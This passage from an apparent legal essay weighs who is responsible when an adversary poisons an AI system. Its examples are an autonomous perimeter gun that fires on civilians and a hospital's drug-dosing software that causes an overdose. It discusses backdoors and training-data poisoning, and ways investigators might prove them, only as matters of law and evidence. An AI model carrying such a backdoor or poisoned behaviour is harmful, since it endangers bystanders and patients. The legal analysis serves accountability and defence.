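In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) examines a similar case in which nobody has tampered with the gun. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards a military base at night and do not respond to warnings. In one version, the gun's software flags them as a threat, human sentries wrongly confirm they are hostile, and the commander orders the gun to fire. In another, a fully autonomous gun fires without human confirmation.

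Pacholska argues that, if no further precautions were feasible, the commander in the first version has not breached the duty of distinction, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. The state is then not responsible for the deaths. In the second version, the deployer has not done everything feasible to verify the target, so the state is responsible through the commander who chose to use the gun, even though no human picked the victims.

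Pacholska supports the first conclusion with a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. Some scholars think intent is irrelevant, because the treaty includes it in the definition of the war crime of attacking civilians but not in the basic rule against such attacks. Pacholska concedes that her reading has only modest support in court decisions and state practice.

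Her analysis suggests that the deployer could not rely on its tests alone in the market case. If the gun fired automatically when a guard could have looked at the shoppers first, the deployer probably failed to take feasible precautions. It has a better defence if a guard checked but saw only a dark, blurred image, or had only seconds to respond to what looked like an ambush.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the human conduct must have helped cause the violation. Pacholska thinks the law of state responsibility doesn't require proof of this, while Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that it does. If an operator has only formal control and no real ability to influence the result, their conduct may not be enough to hold the state responsible. But Boutin also considers the earlier conduct of the people who developed, bought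 or deployed the system, because a decision to adopt a weapon without checking its reliability can contribute directly to a violation.

Both approaches could make the deployer's state responsible for a badly tested gun. Besides paying compensation, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and offer appropriate guarantees that it will not happen again, as Boutin notes. If other guns use the same corrupted model, withdrawing only the one beside the market would not be enough.

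### Proving who corrupted the system

A case against the adversary's state is harder to prove. Investigators would have to show that somebody corrupted the gun, that the corruption caused the shooting, and that whoever did it acted for the state. Under Kwik's test, they would also need evidence of what the adversary could foresee.

Good records would help investigators determine whether the corruption caused the deaths. If the deployer saved the gun's video, investigators could replay it through the suspect model and a clean model trained on the same uncorrupted data. If only the suspect model fired, the corruption probably caused the deaths. Without the video, investigators might have only average error rates. If a clean gun would wrongly fire in 1 of every 1,000 similar scenes and the corrupted gun in 5 of every 1,000, the corruption would account for four fifths of the corrupted gun's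 wrongful shootings. Investigators still could not tell whether this shooting was one of them.

Kwik suggests inferring intentions from technical evidence, such as whether the adversary planted a backdoor or only made the gun less accurate. But the deployer will often be the only party able to examine the gun, and it has an interest in blaming someone else. An independent laboratory would need access to the model, the training data and the video, all of which an army may want to keep secret.

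International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI's opacity and autonomy make mental states difficult and sometimes impossible to determine, which strengthens a trend towards judging states by the effects of their actions. This difficulty is greatest when a machine has made the decision. The people who poisoned the gun had ordinary human intentions and might have left messages or planning documents that show them. Such records are hard to obtain from a hostile intelligence service, but AI's opacity isn't the reason.

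If an armed group corrupted the gun with a state's help, the group's conduct might not be attributable to that state. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* compares two tests for attribution. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only "overall control", which can consist of helping to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions.

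Zigane prefers the second test for cases involving AI because direct orders are hard to prove. However, the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility in its 2007 Bosnian genocide judgment. A government that supplied money and computers to an armed group, but gave no instructions about the gun, could therefore avoid responsibility for the group's act. It might still have breached other obligations by helping.

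States other than the injured one may also be able to act. Zigane explains that states owe compliance with basic rules of international humanitarian law to the whole international community, so any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaching them. That state can take lawful measures to end the violation, such as suspending arms exports. The shoppers' families might get help this way, but only if a government chooses to act. State immunity makes it difficult for them to sue a foreign state in their own courts over what its armed forces did during a war.

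### When corrupted software injures a patient

People harmed by a corrupted civilian AI system may be able to claim compensation without identifying the saboteur. Suppose an adversary poisons the records used to train a hospital's software for calculating drug doses, and a patient suffers serious bleeding after an overdose. The patient could sue the company that sold the software even if nobody ever finds out who altered the records.

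The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules. An injured person generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have to put these rules into national law, so a claim will depend on the law of the country concerned.

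Under Article 13, a manufacturer is no less liable to the victim when a third party also contributed to the harm. The company could try to recover the money from the saboteur. But sabotage alone does not make the product defective. A court would have to find that the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect or than the law required. In deciding this, the court could consider the cybersecurity requirements for such products.

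Proving a defect in a complicated AI model could be very expensive. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for a patient, the court must presume the defect, or its link to the injury, once the patient shows that it is likely. The company may rebut the presumption. Courts can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which helps when it holds the training records.

Under the directive, manufacturers may avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could protect a company from liability for an unusually well-hidden backdoor. It would be weak if standard checks on the records would have revealed invented patients, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than on what the company knew. EU countries may restrict the defence in some circumstances.

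The directive compensates only individuals, so a business that loses money because of a poisoned market forecast can't use it. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a corrupted model may therefore fall outside these rules, but a company that sells a medical product containing that model does not.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with poisoning. Article 15 requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to change how the systems behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the perimeter gun.

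These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including many medical devices. For more than a year and a half, a patient may therefore be able to sue under the new liability rules but not rely on a binding duty under the AI Act to guard against poisoning. Medical safety rules apply in the meantime.

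The hospital may be liable too. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) discusses an example in UK law in which a National Health Service trust buys an AI diagnostic tool that harms a patient. The trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer for the defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has taken responsibility for. The example doesn't involve sabotage, but the reasoning doesn't depend on how the defect arose.

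### Where nobody has to answer

In the market case, it is still possible that neither side has broken the law. This is most likely if the adversary had no specific reason to expect civilian deaths, the deployer took every feasible precaution, and the rule of distinction excuses honest mistakes. The adversary might still have breached its duty of constant care, but that is less certain when it doesn't know where the deployer will use the weapon. If the adversary altered the data before the war, the rules on attacks may not have covered its act.

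Pacholska argues that this gap comes from existing humanitarian law, not from AI. Human sentries can also mislead a commander into an honest mistake that kills civilians. This correctly describes the deployer's position, but sabotage adds a party that caused the error on purpose. Under Kwik's approach, that party can still avoid an attacker's duties because it knew too little about how the deployer would use the weapon. The less the saboteur can predict the effects, the less the law requires of it, even though bystanders have the most reason to worry in those cases.

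Pacholska proposes treating future weapons that could change their own rules of operation as agents of the state, so that their conduct would be attributable to it without blaming a commander. This would not help the market victims much, because their difficulty is establishing that the state broke the law, not connecting the gun to the state.

A rule that made the deployer pay for harm regardless of fault would help the shoppers' families more, because they would not have to prove who corrupted the gun's AI or what the engineers foresaw. States have already accepted such a rule for damage that their space objects cause on the ground. The deployer could try to recover the cost from the adversary, and it would have a stronger reason to keep weapons it has doubts about away from markets.

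The main objection to making the deployer compensate victims is that an adversary could exploit the rule, since each successful act of sabotage would cost its opponent money. A shared compensation fund would spread that cost but weaken the deployer's incentive to be careful. States could reduce the problem by requiring the deployer to compensate victims first while still holding the saboteur legally responsible. No general rule of this kind exists for weapons, and states that rely heavily on autonomous systems would have the most to lose by agreeing to one.
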